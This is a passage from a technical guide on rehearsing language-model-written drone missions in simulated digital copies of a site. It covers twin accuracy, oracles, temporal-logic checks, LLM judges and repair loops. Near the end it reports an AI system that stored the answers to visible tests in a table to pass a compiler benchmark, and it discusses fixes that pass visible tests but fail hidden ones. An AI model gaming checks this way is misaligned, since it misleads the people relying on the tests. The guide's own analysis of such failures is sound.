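| Photogrammetry | Survey flight and processing | A few centimetres with ground markers | Wires, glass, branches behind leaves |
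| Laser scanning | Survey flight with a scanner | Several centimetres | Glass, wires lost in clean-up |
| Gaussian splatting | Photographs or video, and a powerful graphics card | Realistic images, less reliable shapes | Solid surfaces, unless it is paired with a mesh |
| Drawing by hand | Plans or a few measurements | As good as the measurements | Anything not on the plans |

The work of building a copy rises quickly with area. The four sites in HUGE-Bench cover 6.45 km² in total, and each took 8 to 10 hours of professional flying and 12 to 15 hours of processing. A single mast takes much less work. Free terrain data plus a hand-drawn mast and wires are enough for a waypoint plan, and the operator can skip splatting unless the program has to interpret images.

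### Rehearsed in a copy, then flown

Researchers have flown drones at several sites after working in digital copies of them, though none of the flights below used a plan from a language model. GaussFly gives the clearest comparison between results in a copy and in the real place. It trained a neural network to steer a drone to a goal in the copy of one room, then tested it in the copy of a second room, where the network succeeded in 84% of attempts. In the real rooms, it succeeded in 80% of 20 flights in the first and 65% of 20 in the second.

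The gap in the second room is probably wider than those figures suggest, because the simulation used a stricter definition of success. A real flight succeeded if the drone came within 0.5 m of the goal. Under roughly that definition, the simulated success rate was 88.5%. Some obstacles and surfaces in the real rooms also differed from the copies, so copying errors may explain only part of the gap.

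Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025), in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, prepared for a competition at a German airbase that banned satellite positioning. The organisers also banned reconnaissance flights, so the team built its digital copy of the site from public terrain and building data. Software placed invented trees within woodland outlines taken from satellite images. The copy was still good enough for developing a navigation method that recognises tall objects, and the team won. In six competition flights of about 0.9 to 1.4 km, the position error was 6 to 11 m. The paper gives no matching figures from simulation, so it shows that the copy was useful but not how accurate it was. One flight ended when a faulty Wi-Fi card restarted the onboard computer, a failure that could not have been predicted from any map of the site.

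Russell Bernal and colleagues had a similar problem on the farm. One drone had to find a person and send the person's position to a second drone. This worked repeatedly with simulated aircraft and the real onboard computers, but in the field the messages arrived with different delays and some went missing.

The aircraft itself also behaves differently in simulation and in reality. *AgiPIX* (2026) compares an indoor inspection drone with its simulated version on the same paths. The typical tracking error was 6 cm in simulation and 14 cm in reality on a figure of eight, and 4 cm and 10 cm on a spiral. Errors this small matter in a cluttered room, but at the mast an error in the map is likely to be much larger.

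### How a copy goes out of date

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US accident investigations, Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from rooftops at about 06:58 and saw no obstruction. The crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00, and the first drone struck it at 09:49, less than three hours after the scan. The planned route was about 61 m above the ground, and the crane reached about 60 m. According to DroneDJ, Amazon told reporters that the drones had worked properly but that it had added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

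Parts of a site change at different rates. The terrain may stay the same for decades, while trees grow taller every year and lose their leaves every autumn. A rigger can add an antenna or a wire on any day. The operator should therefore date each layer of the digital copy separately, using the day it was measured, because the download date can be years later. Neighbouring tiles of a streamed map may also come from different years.

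Before the flight, the operator can ask the mast's owner about recent work, look for official notices about cranes, and compare the twin with new photographs. On the day, the drone can first photograph the mast from a safe distance, and the operator can compare the photograph with a render of the twin from the same camera position. Somebody with binoculars should still check for new wires, since a photograph can miss them for the same reason the original survey did.

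An out-of-date twin is worse than none if the operator relies on it and drops other precautions. Without a twin, a careful operator would keep well away from the mast or have someone watch the flight. A twin that shows clear air may make both seem unnecessary. Suppose that, after the twin was built, a rigger fitted a 3 m antenna arm that points south-east at flight height. The aircraft cuts that corner 7.1 m from the mast, so it would pass only about 4 m from the end of the arm, but every simulated flight would still show 7.1 m of clearance.

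The old twin is still useful for rejecting plans. If the drone hits the hill in simulation, the plan is bad whatever has changed at the mast. But before approving a plan, somebody has to check on the day of the flight that the air around the mast is still clear.

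## Judging whether the simulated flight did what was asked

A simulated flight produces a log of where the aircraft went and, if the simulator has a camera, photographs. The test oracle uses these records to determine whether the flight passed.

The simplest oracle checks only whether the aircraft crashed. Stricter ones compare the flight with a reference path, written rules, or formulas that also cover the order and timing of events. A language model can also judge the flight from its log, which is the most flexible approach, though not the most reliable.

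### No crash

Most simulators report collisions, so a crash check takes very little work to add. It rejects the mast plan that flies into the hillside, as long as the simulated terrain includes the hill. But it passes an aircraft that never takes off or one that photographs the wrong mast. It would also have passed some of the failed missions in the PX4 tests by Ramos Silva and Burke, in which the aircraft armed, climbed and then stayed above its launch point.

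### Distance from a reference path

If the operator already knows the right path, a program can measure how far the aircraft strayed from it. A success rate means little without the allowed distance, which varies widely between studies. Astu and Simmhan accept 0.2 m for missions with a fixed route, Astu and colleagues accept 2 m at each waypoint, and Ramos Silva and Burke accept 20 m on arrival.

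This oracle suits a request such as "fly a square with 60 m sides", but on the mast mission it can pass a riskier plan and fail a safer one. AeroEval, the testing system by Astu and colleagues, compares waypoints in turn and fails any flight that has more or fewer than the reference. If the reference is the original list of four viewpoints, the plan that cuts the corners 7.1 m from the mast passes because it reaches every viewpoint. A safer plan that adds a waypoint at each corner fails because it has more waypoints than the reference.

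*UAV-Flow++* (2026), a benchmark for drones that follow spoken-style instructions, avoids part of this problem by scoring task completion separately from similarity to the reference path.

### Written rules over the flight log

Rules describe what every good flight must have in common, whatever its path. For the mast mission, the operator can turn each part of the request into a condition that a short program can check. The results below are for an invented flight of a corrected plan that goes around the corners.

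| Part of the request | Condition | Result in simulation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10 m distance" | Never closer than 8 m to the mast | Closest approach 8.6 m | 0.6 m |
| "from four sides" | Pass within 2 m of each viewpoint | Worst miss 0.9 m | 1.1 m |
| "30 m above ground" | Between 27 and 33 m above ground at each photograph | 29.2 to 30.5 m | 2.2 m |
| "return and land" | Land within 5 m of the launch point | 1.2 m away | 3.8 m |
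| "photograph it" | One photograph from each viewpoint | Four photographs | Yes or no |

The first condition sets the limit at 8 m because the viewpoints are 10 m from the mast. With a 10 m limit, the slightest overshoot would fail the flight. Here the aircraft overshot the southern viewpoint by 1.4 m before it stopped.

Ramos Silva and Burke judged all their flights with rules of this kind, using recorded positions and heights and ignoring the model's own report, which was often wrong. Their failure count also depended on how a rule was worded. One of their missions orders the drone to fly 50 km away, far outside its permitted area, and the safe outcome is that it doesn't go. Some models refused in words, while others sent the command and the server blocked it. Counting both outcomes as passes gives 123 failures in the 1,037 scored trials, while counting only a blocked command as a pass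 gives 172. Both rules are defensible, because the first measures whether the aircraft stayed safe and the second whether the barrier worked.

They also relaxed the arrival distance from 15 m to 20 m after the flights, to match the figure their software had given the models. They disclose the change, which affected only three verdicts. An operator should still write the conditions before seeing the plan, because it is tempting to loosen a rule that a promising plan has just failed. The rules can also leave out part of the request, such as a hover time.

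### Temporal logic and the margin of a pass

Some conditions depend on order and timing. Signal temporal logic is a notation for writing them so that a program can check them against a log. It combines measurements with operators such as G, "always", and F, "eventually", each with a time window in seconds. Part of the mast mission could read:

G[0,600](distance to mast ≥ 8) ∧ F[0,600](distance to south viewpoint ≤ 2)

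In words, the aircraft stays at least 8 m from the mast throughout the first 600 seconds and comes within 2 m of the southern viewpoint at some moment in that time. The symbol ∧ means "and".

The notation also gives each flight a number, called its robustness, which is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. Silano, Caballero and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Temporal Logic Approach for Task-Based Coordination of Multi-Aerial Systems*, use it to plan inspections of wind turbines, but the same arithmetic works for judging a flight afterwards. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, because the worst moment decides. "Eventually" takes the largest, because one good moment is enough. "And" takes the smallest margin among its parts. For the distance to the mast, d(t), at time t:

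robustness = smallest value of (d(t) − 8) = 8.6 − 8 = 0.6 m

The original plan, which cuts the corners, scores 7.1 − 8 = −0.9 m and fails. If the nearest pass to the southern viewpoint was the 0.9 m in the table, the margin there is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 m. The whole formula then scores 0.6 m, the smaller of the two margins.

A margin of 0.6 m means the aircraft could have flown up to 0.6 m closer to the mast without breaking the rule. That margin is poor if the mast may not be where the simulation places it. Russell Bernal and colleagues measured an average position error of 1.5 m with their terrain model on the Michigan farm. If the error at the mast is similar, the operator should treat 0.6 m as a failure and ask for a wider path.

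The log must also record positions often enough. Suppose the aircraft cuts the corner at 10 m/s and the log stores one position a second. The two stored positions nearest the mast could each be 5 m from the point of closest approach and about 8.7 m from the mast. The calculated margin would then be +0.7 m when the true margin is −0.9 m. At 20 positions a second, the stored positions are half a metre apart and the error almost disappears.

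An operator is better off listing a margin for each condition and reading the smallest in each unit, since it makes little sense to combine metres and battery percentages in a single minimum. Silano and colleagues also describe weights that make some conditions count for more, which helps a planner choose between conflicting tasks, but a safety distance should stay pass or fail.

### Formulas that check the wrong thing

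A formula can be precise and still differ from what the operator meant. For example, the condition "eventually within 5 m of the launch point" is already true at take-off, so it doesn't check that the drone comes home. The formula has to require the fourth photograph first and the landing after it.

Language models can write these formulas. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to write them. It matched the expected formula exactly on 98.0% of 4,000 test sentences, compared with 45.2% without that training. They then flew a real drone that had to search three areas within 60 seconds and avoid five no-fly zones. The formula for "search" only requires the drone to be inside each area at some moment, so clipping a corner of each would satisfy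 it.

Timing is another common source of error. *ReasonSTL* (2026) reports that even a model trained for this translation can apply a condition to the wrong period. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that questions the user before writing a formula, contains an example. The request is for one signal to decrease by 0.5 for 30 seconds, starting when another signal first exceeds 0.2. The printed formula instead requires the signal to stay below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds of the log. The same error would turn "once near the mast, fly slowly for 30 seconds" into a check on the 30 seconds after take-off, about 2 km from the mast.

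Having a person read the formula is a weak safeguard. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of rules for a simple capture-the-flag game. They asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether such a plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey them. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve faulty rules, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formulas in English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants with experience in formal methods did better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

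People may find it easier to judge flights than formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which the user labels example runs as acceptable or not, and software discards every formula that conflicts with those labels. The operator could compare a track that cuts the corner with one that goes around the mast, and reject the first without reading any logic.

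### A language model as judge

A language model can read the request, a description of the site and the flight log, and decide whether the flight did what was asked. Nobody has to write rules in advance, which is useful for missions with many good solutions, such as searching a field for a person and then following them.

How well this works depends on what the model has to compare. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026), simulated drones look for something and write a short report, and Gemini 3 Flash compares the report with the correct answer. A human check of 150 runs found three disagreements, and in all three the model was stricter than the human. It rejected "red and white antennas" when the correct answer was "cell tower", while the human accepted it. Requiring identical wording would have cut the measured success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34.8% to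 19.1%.

Judging a flight path is a different task because it requires geometry. The judge in AeroEval receives the path as a list of positions, headings and hover times, and the obstacles as a description in words. It has no tool for calculating distances. On the mast mission, such a judge would receive four viewpoints, each 10 m from the mast, and would have to work out that the line between two of them passes 7.1 m from the mast. A few lines of code can calculate this exactly and give the same answer every time. It makes more sense to calculate distances, heights and times in code, give the results to the model, and have it assess the parts that are hard to put into numbers.

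### AeroEval

AeroEval (October 2026) combines program checks, simulation and a language-model judge. Most of its tests use programs from AeroGen, a generator by Astu and Simmhan. AeroGen supplements the request with descriptions of the drone, its software and the site, which raised its success rate on five types of mission from 8% to 100% of runs.

A program goes through three stages:

1. **Program checks.** Ordinary software confirms that the Python code parses and that the commands exist. A language model checks the order of the commands and whether the code covers every phase of the mission, such as the return to base.
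2. **Simulated flight.** The program flies in AirSim or in Gazebo with PX4, and AeroEval records the path and events.
3. **Trajectory check.** If the mission has a reference path, software compares the waypoints. Otherwise, the language-model judge decides.

When a program fails, AeroEval sends a diagnosis to the generator, and the new program starts from stage 1. The main tests allowed 15 attempts. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an attempt cost about $0.03.

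An earlier system called CLG, which already used feedback from the simulator, solved 11 of 20 navigation tasks. With AeroEval added, it solved 19. It succeeded on nine tasks it had previously failed, and failed one it had previously solved, which was to fly a square at a set height and heading.

The more demanding tests covered five mission types with ten runs each, again using o3-mini. AeroGen alone had one attempt per run.

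| Mission type | AeroGen alone | With AeroEval | Programs that passed stage 1 and failed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery to several places | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12 |
| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 27 |
| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Radio-tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 64 |
| Search and track | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Total | 17 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 103 |

The last column gives the study's strongest evidence for testing missions in simulation before flight. AeroGen produced 293 programs during these runs, and 151 passed the program checks. Of those 151, 103 (more than two thirds) then failed in simulation or at the trajectory check.

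Radio-tower inspection, the type closest to the mast mission, was the hardest. The drone has to search a large area, find the towers, inspect each one and resume the search. Runs needed 12.8 attempts on average, and a successful one took up to 2.4 hours.

Astu and colleagues also tested the stages separately, allowing one initial program and up to three new ones per run. Runs succeeded 44% of the time with only the program checks, 56% with only the trajectory check, and 88% with the full system. The two kinds of check find different faults. When only the program checks were used, eight of ten deliveries hit a building and all ten farm surveys began at the wrong edge of the field. Four of ten search missions contained invalid commands when only the trajectory check was used.

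### How far to trust the AeroEval figures

In these results, a run counts as a success when AeroEval's own checks accept one of the run's programs. The figure of 44 out of 50 is therefore an acceptance rate, which equals the true success rate only if AeroEval never accepts a bad flight.

Astu and colleagues had experts label 15 flights, and the experts rejected 12. The language-model judge accepted three of those 12, a false acceptance rate of 25%. With so few flights, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 53%. The judge also accepted all three flights that the experts approved, but three are too few to show that it rarely rejects good ones.

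Even a modest rate of false acceptance matters when most flights are bad. After the program checks, AeroEval rejected 103 programs and accepted 48. If the later checks let through a quarter of bad flights, the 103 rejected programs were three quarters of about 137 bad ones, and the other 34 or so were among the 48 accepted. At a false acceptance rate of 9%, about 10 of the accepted programs would be bad. These estimates are rough, since the 12 flights may have been unusually difficult to judge and a collision is easier to detect than a poor survey. Experts could measure the false acceptances more directly by labelling a random sample of the accepted flights. Until then, 88% is best read as an upper limit, especially as every new attempt gives a bad program another chance to be accepted.

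The judge gave 14 of the 15 flights the same verdict three times in a row, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with it on 87%. But a judge can repeat the same mistake, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. By default, o3-mini both wrote the programs and judged them, and Astu and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce matching errors. Using a different model as judge would help, but the two models could still share mistakes because they would read the same description of the site. For example, neither could account for a guy wire missing from that description.

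The starting point of 17 in 50 also reflects a weak model. In Astu and Simmhan's own tests in 2026, AeroGen completed every run of the five mission types on the first attempt with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. AeroEval would probably bring a much smaller gain for an operator using a current model.

The two studies also report different success rates for the same models. AeroGen's first-attempt success rate with o3-mini was 64% in its own study and 34% in the AeroEval study. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 92% and 42%. Astu and Simmhan judged flights against reference paths and written conditions, so the choice of oracle may explain part of the difference. The test conditions also differed. For instance, search and track was tested in a real field in one study and in a simulator in the other.

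The full system scored 88% with a limit of either 15 attempts or four. This is hard to reconcile with the tower inspections in the longer test, which needed more than 12 attempts on average. The finding that the two kinds of check work better together is more convincing than the exact percentages.

Three accepted programs then flew a DJI Ryze Tello, a very small drone. The drone completed a delivery, a farm survey and a search-and-track mission, once each, without human intervention. The three missions did not include a tower inspection. These flights show that the programs can run on real hardware, but not that AeroEval can release them without human review. An expert had read each program first, the distances were shorter than in simulation, and the drone flew under supervision in an open field about 50 m in radius.

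### What the mast conditions leave out

The mast flight in the earlier table passed every condition, but it came within about 0.9 m of the guy wire on the south side when the aircraft overshot the southern viewpoint. The rule measured only the distance to the mast, which was 8.6 m at that point. A better rule would measure the distance to the nearest solid object in the site model. The plan would then fail even without the overshoot, because the southern viewpoint is only 2 m from the wire.

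The conditions also check the number of photographs but not whether they are usable. Part of this check is easy to add because the log contains the aircraft's heading and speed. If the camera points 5° to one side at a distance of 10 m, the centre of the picture is about 0.9 m off target. At 5 m/s with an exposure of 1/500 second, the aircraft moves 1 cm while the shutter is open, enough to blur a small crack. Silano and colleagues limit the drone's speed near turbine blades for this reason, and also require it to stay in each target area for a minimum time.

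Other faults appear only in the pictures. For the photograph from the north side, the camera faces south, which at midday in Europe or North America can mean straight into the sun. A simulator shows the glare only if the date and time are set correctly and the lighting is realistic. Simulators usually don't model focus, dirt on the lens or a full memory card. The operator should check the framing in the simulated photographs and take a test picture with the real camera to check the rest.

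### When the request has more than one meaning

Every oracle compares the flight with someone's interpretation of the request, so if that interpretation is wrong, a stricter oracle only enforces the mistake more exactly. Fang and colleagues distinguish vague requests, which leave out a detail, from ambiguous ones, which have two or more plausible meanings. The mast request is vague because it gives no speed and no wind limit. It is also ambiguous. The "10 m distance" could apply only to the photographs or to the whole time near the mast, and it could be measured from the mast's centre, its outermost antenna or its wires. Even "four sides" is unclear, since many lattice masts are triangular.

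Language models often miss ambiguity in requirements. When Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models on technical requirements, the best model correctly judged whether a sentence was ambiguous about 55% of the time. Three computer science students reached 72%, and a detector trained for the task reached 93%. The strongest models are now well ahead of those tested, so the gap may have narrowed. Asking the user about unclear points before writing the formula produced correct formulas 67% of the time on one test set and 71% on another, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier method.

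Another approach is to have two models read the request separately. Zuzuárregui and Carpin, in *As You Wish*, tested this on a ground-based farm robot. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan and another writes the formula, without seeing each other's work. GPT-5 judges whether example runs that satisfy the formula fit the request, and a conventional program then checks the plan against the formula. The system succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts with explicit wording and 19 of 25 with looser wording, such as "low" in place of a temperature.

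One request was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean one reading at each tree, two at each tree, or two between them. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and the model that wrote the formula corrected it. But GPT-5 had only the request and the site information, so it could pick the most likely meaning but couldn't know what the user wanted. If all three models had made the same wrong guess, the plan would have passed.

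A clear request can also be mistaken. A farmer asked the same robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field that measures about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the formulas covered the order of tasks, not whether the row would fit.

For the mast mission, the operator can avoid most of this with a few minutes of work before the language model writes any plan. The operator should write the conditions in plain words with numbers, for example "stay at least 8 m from the mast and every wire from arrival to departure". Whoever ordered the inspection should then confirm them, since no flight log can show what that person meant.

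## Letting the language model repair its plan from simulator feedback

When a simulated flight fails, an operator who can't read the program can send the language model a description of the failure, ask for a new version and test that in simulation. A few rounds of this may fix a bad mast plan, or may produce one that passes the simulation but is still bad.

### How the loop works

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Closed-Loop UAV Operation with Semantic Observations*, built a repair loop for drone programs and tested it in AirSim. It works like this:

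1. A language model writes a program from the request.
2. The simulator flies the program. If a command fails, the system records the error message.
3. Ordinary code describes the flight in words. It reads the aircraft's position and heading before and after each command, subtracts one from the other, and writes down the change.
4. A second language model, the judge, compares the description with the request and lists the mismatches.
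5. The first model receives the list and writes a new program, which goes back to step 2.
6. The loop stops when the judge answers "YES" or the permitted rounds run out.

On the mast mission, the description of the move from the southern to the eastern viewpoint would give the distance flown, 10 m north and 10 m east, and the aircraft's new position. It would omit that the aircraft passed 7.1 m from the mast on the way, because step 3 uses only the two ends of each move. The operator should therefore have the code add the closest distance to the mast. The judge can then report that the plan broke the 8 m limit, and the model can add a waypoint 10 m east and 10 m south of the mast, which keeps the new path at least 10 m away.

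### The one-shot baseline

A repair loop is worth adding only if it beats a single attempt with a good prompt. *GSCE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a prompt, named after its four parts: guidelines, skills, constraints and examples. The guidelines set the model's role and forbid it to invent commands, and the skills are the commands it may use. The constraints cover facts that models often get wrong, such as that AirSim measures height downwards. Three worked examples apply those constraints step by step.

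Wang and colleagues tested the prompt on 44 short AirSim tasks, such as turning 90° clockwise and then flying 4 m to the left. In that example, an aircraft that starts facing north should end up 4 m north of where it started. When the prompt contained only a role and a list of commands, GPT-4-Turbo succeeded 7.6% of the time and GPT-4o 17.4%. The full prompt raised these rates to 90.9% and 89.4%, respectively. Adding only the constraints or only the examples gave success rates between 52% and 67%.

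For the closed-loop study, the group switched to o3-mini, which completed all 44 tasks with the same prompt and no repair. They therefore added 20 harder tasks of 6 to 19 actions each, such as flying a figure of eight while always facing forwards. The one-shot success rate on these harder tasks was 66.7%.

### What feedback added

With the full loop, Wang and colleagues reached a success rate of 85.0% on the harder tasks, averaged over three repeats. The rate was 73.3% when the judge received numbers instead of words. It fell to 50.0% when a single model wrote the program and judged the flight, well below the one-shot result, so poor feedback can be worse than none. Even on the 44 easy tasks, the rate was 95.5% with numerical feedback, compared with 100% for a single attempt, presumably because the judge's feedback called for changes to programs that were already right.

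These figures are more trustworthy than a count of the plans the judge accepted, because the researchers compared each final flight with a known correct one, allowing an error of 1 m in position and 4° in heading. The result may still depend on details of the set-up, since the same CLG system solved only 11 of the 20 tasks in the tests by Astu and colleagues.

Success was highest at about six rounds of repair and then declined slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to language models' tendency to give in to criticism and make unnecessary changes.

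The judge was also o3-mini, so the loop's advantage over self-judging came from separate instructions, not a different model. When the judge's instructions only defined its role, the loop reached 75.0%. The rest of the gain came from written rules and sample flights, some of which were close to the test tasks. One rule requires the judge to check that an aircraft examining a square area faces inwards. A mast operator would have to write equally specific rules to expect a similar gain.

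### Why words helped more than coordinates

If the aircraft flies 5 m east while facing north, the numeric version of the change is [0, 5, 0, 0]. The judge has to interpret the second number as east and the third as down, and add up all the earlier turns to work out which way the aircraft is facing. The worded version is "Move 5 meters East while facing North", followed by the position. Code has already done the arithmetic, so the judge only has to compare one description with another. The judge can also identify the exact fault, for instance that the aircraft flew west instead of east in action 12.

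Part of the advantage may come from the extra information, though. The numerical judge received only the changes, while the worded description also included the current heading and position. The study did not test a list of numbers with those two added, which might have done nearly as well.

In the mast example, the feedback "Between photographs 1 and 2, the aircraft came within 7.1 m of the mast; the limit is 8 m" is better than either 400 seconds of coordinates or "the flight failed".

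### Predicting the flight from the program

Setting up a simulator takes skill, and simulating a long mission takes time. A follow-up paper, *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), replaces the simulator with another language model. This model reads the program and writes out what the aircraft would do, without any physics calculations. The judge then compares this predicted flight with the request.

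They ran the 20 harder tasks three times each on AirSim's simple controller and on PX4 with Gazebo. They also tried direct code review, in which a model reads the program and decides whether it fits the request, without first writing out the flight. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| Source of feedback | AirSim, o3-mini | AirSim, o4-mini | PX4, o3-mini | PX4, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
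| Direct code review | 43.3 | 33.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| Simulated flight, in numbers | 73.3 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| Simulated flight, in words | 85.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 93.3 |
| Predicted flight, in words | 85.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 93.3 |

Each figure covers 60 runs, so small differences mean little. On PX4 with o3-mini, verbal feedback from the simulator beat the predicted flight by one run and numerical feedback by three. Verbal feedback's lead over numerical feedback in all four columns is more convincing. Direct code review did badly everywhere. In AirSim with o3-mini, it scored 43.3%, compared with 66.7% for one attempt with no review.

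The predicted flights did so well partly because the tasks involved hardly any physics. The aircraft flew simple shapes with nothing nearby to hit. The program for the mast mission doesn't describe the hill, the guy wires or the aircraft's overshoot, so a model that reads only the program can't predict a collision caused by any of them.

Wang and colleagues report that the predictions were accurate for 97.5% of programs with o3-mini and 100% with o4-mini, but they tested only correct programs, and the purpose of a rehearsal is to catch faulty ones. Given a faulty program, a model may describe the flight the programmer seems to have wanted instead of the one the code would produce, especially as the prompt begins by asking it to infer the program's intention. One of the two sample answers printed with the prompt mistakenly swaps east and west on two legs of a square.

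A separate test, in which the researchers put at least one error into a program for each task, gives some indirect evidence about faulty programs. Working from predicted flights, the judge handled 90.0% of these programs correctly with o3-mini and 91.7% with o4-mini, compared with 91.7% and 93.3% when it worked from simulated flights. The predictions must therefore have exposed most of the errors, although deliberately inserted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own. It makes sense to use a predicted flight as a lightweight check before simulation, but not as a replacement for it.

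The closed-loop study reports no real flights. In the follow-up, the researchers used programs from the prediction loop to fly eight of the tasks on a Holybro X500 V2, a quadcopter running PX4. The success rates were 87.5% with o3-mini and 91.7% with o4-mini, consistent with 21 and 22 successes in 24 flights each. The researchers did not fly unrepaired programs for comparison, so the flights don't show how much the repair contributed.

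### The price of trying again

Retrying also gives bad plans more chances to pass, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 20% of the model's plans are good and the test oracle passes all of them. It also passes 25% of the bad ones, the rate that Astu and colleagues measured for AeroEval's judge. One attempt then has three possible results:

- The oracle accepts a good plan: 0.20.
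- The oracle accepts a bad plan: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20.
- The oracle rejects the plan: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

The loop reaches a second attempt only after a rejection, a third only after two, and so on. The chance of ending with a bad accepted plan within four attempts is therefore

0.20 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³) = 0.435.

For n attempts, this becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ), which approaches one half.

| Attempts allowed | Apparent success | Good plan accepted | Bad plan accepted | Nothing accepted |
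|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| 4 | 87% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 13% |
| 15 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 50% | Nearly 0% |

Half of the accepted plans are bad, however many attempts the loop allows. Retrying only makes it more likely that the operator gets an accepted plan, so an operator who sees only the second column would wrongly think that retrying had almost solved the problem.

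A better model or a better oracle would lower the proportion of accepted plans that are bad. If 90% of the model's plans were good, about 3% of the accepted plans would be bad. If the model stayed the same but the oracle passed only 5% of bad plans, about 17% of the accepted plans would be bad.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so each new plan has the same 20% chance of being good and each bad plan has the same 25% chance of passing, whatever happened before. Neither assumption is quite true in a repair loop. Useful feedback should make later plans better than the first, but a model may also repeat one mistake indefinitely. On one of the 20 harder tasks, the loop built by Wang and colleagues ended with 94.4% of the actions correct in all three repeats, so it never delivered a fully correct program.

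The difficulty of the mission matters too. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), language models answered programming problems repeatedly until an answer passed a limited set of tests. More thorough tests then showed which accepted answers were wrong. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and the hard ones remained. If a mission is so hard that none of the model's plans are good, an oracle that passes 25% of bad plans will accept one within four attempts 68% of the time.

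Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts were worth making. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit for the four models in that comparison was five attempts or fewer, and in some cases zero, even if computing was free. In the mast example, with the numbers in the table, an accepted plan is as likely to be bad as good. If a crash costs more than the photographs are worth, no number of attempts makes it sensible to fly only because this oracle accepted the plan.

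### Looking again before accepting

Collecting more evidence about the flight may be the best way to reduce false acceptances. *Fly-by-Code* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested this using newer models on a simulated flying robot with an arm and a camera. Claude Opus 5 wrote a program for tasks such as putting tools away or opening a cabinet, and could revise it up to ten times. After each attempt, the model decided whether the task was complete.

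When the language model had only the program's messages and a final camera image, it declared 44 of 60 trials complete and was wrong about 25 of them. An empty gripper, for instance, could mean that the robot had put the tool on the shelf or dropped it. Lee and colleagues then let the model write a second program after each attempt to investigate. This program could move the camera to a better viewpoint or try a physical test, such as lifting a load to see whether it was too heavy. The simulator reset everything before the next attempt. With the second program, the model declared 50 trials complete and was wrong about five, and the overall success rate rose from 31.7% to 75%.

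Giving the model more data helped less than letting it run tests to answer a specific question. In one task, the robot had to carry loads without knowing its weight limit. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 20% of trials when it worked through a coding tool with access to all the videos and logs, compared with 100% when it ran its own tests. Lee and colleagues also flew two of the finished programs unchanged on a real robot, where one succeeded in four of five trials and the other in three of five.

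After each mast flight, a similar second program could fly a simulated camera along the guy wires or measure the distance from the whole path to every solid object. It should run only in simulation, because a test that deliberately touches things could damage a real mast.

### Plans that fit the checker

Repair can also produce a plan that meets the oracle's pass criteria but serves the mission less well. Suppose the feedback is that the aircraft came within 7.8 m of the mast, and the minimum distance is 8 m. The smallest repair moves the path out by 0.2 m. The new plan passes with no margin, so a gust may push the aircraft back inside the limit.

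The clearest measurements of this come from ordinary software. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix reported faults in open-source programs. Generated tests served as the visible check, and the developers' own tests stayed hidden. Of the 229 first-attempt fixes that passed the visible tests, 50 (22%) failed the hidden ones. Repair brought another 22 fixes through the visible tests, but 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden ones. Some of this increase is expected, since the faults that needed repair were probably harder. But telling the model only "pass" or "fail", without showing it the tests, barely helped. Of the 14 fixes that passed after this limited feedback, eight (57%) still failed the hidden tests.

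*SpecBench* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an AI system, asked to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run), instead stored the answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Such deliberate tricks were rare. Far more often, a program handled each feature separately but failed when the hidden tests combined them. The equivalent at the mast would be a plan that handles the slope and a headwind separately but not together.

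Repairs can also fit a plan to the simulator's errors. If the simulated site lacks part of a guy wire, the model may respond to a collision report by moving the path into the gap, where the real aircraft would hit the wire. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), who work with robot arms, write that skills developed purely in simulation can often exploit its inaccuracies. They don't measure how often, but they designed their system around the problem. The AI practises on many varied tasks, repeats earlier ones to check that it can still do them, and then has a few trials on the real robot. After each real trial, it corrects the simulator where its results differ from the robot's. Such trial and error may suit a robot arm folding towels, but it is too dangerous for a drone flying beside a mast.

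### Limits on repair for the mast mission

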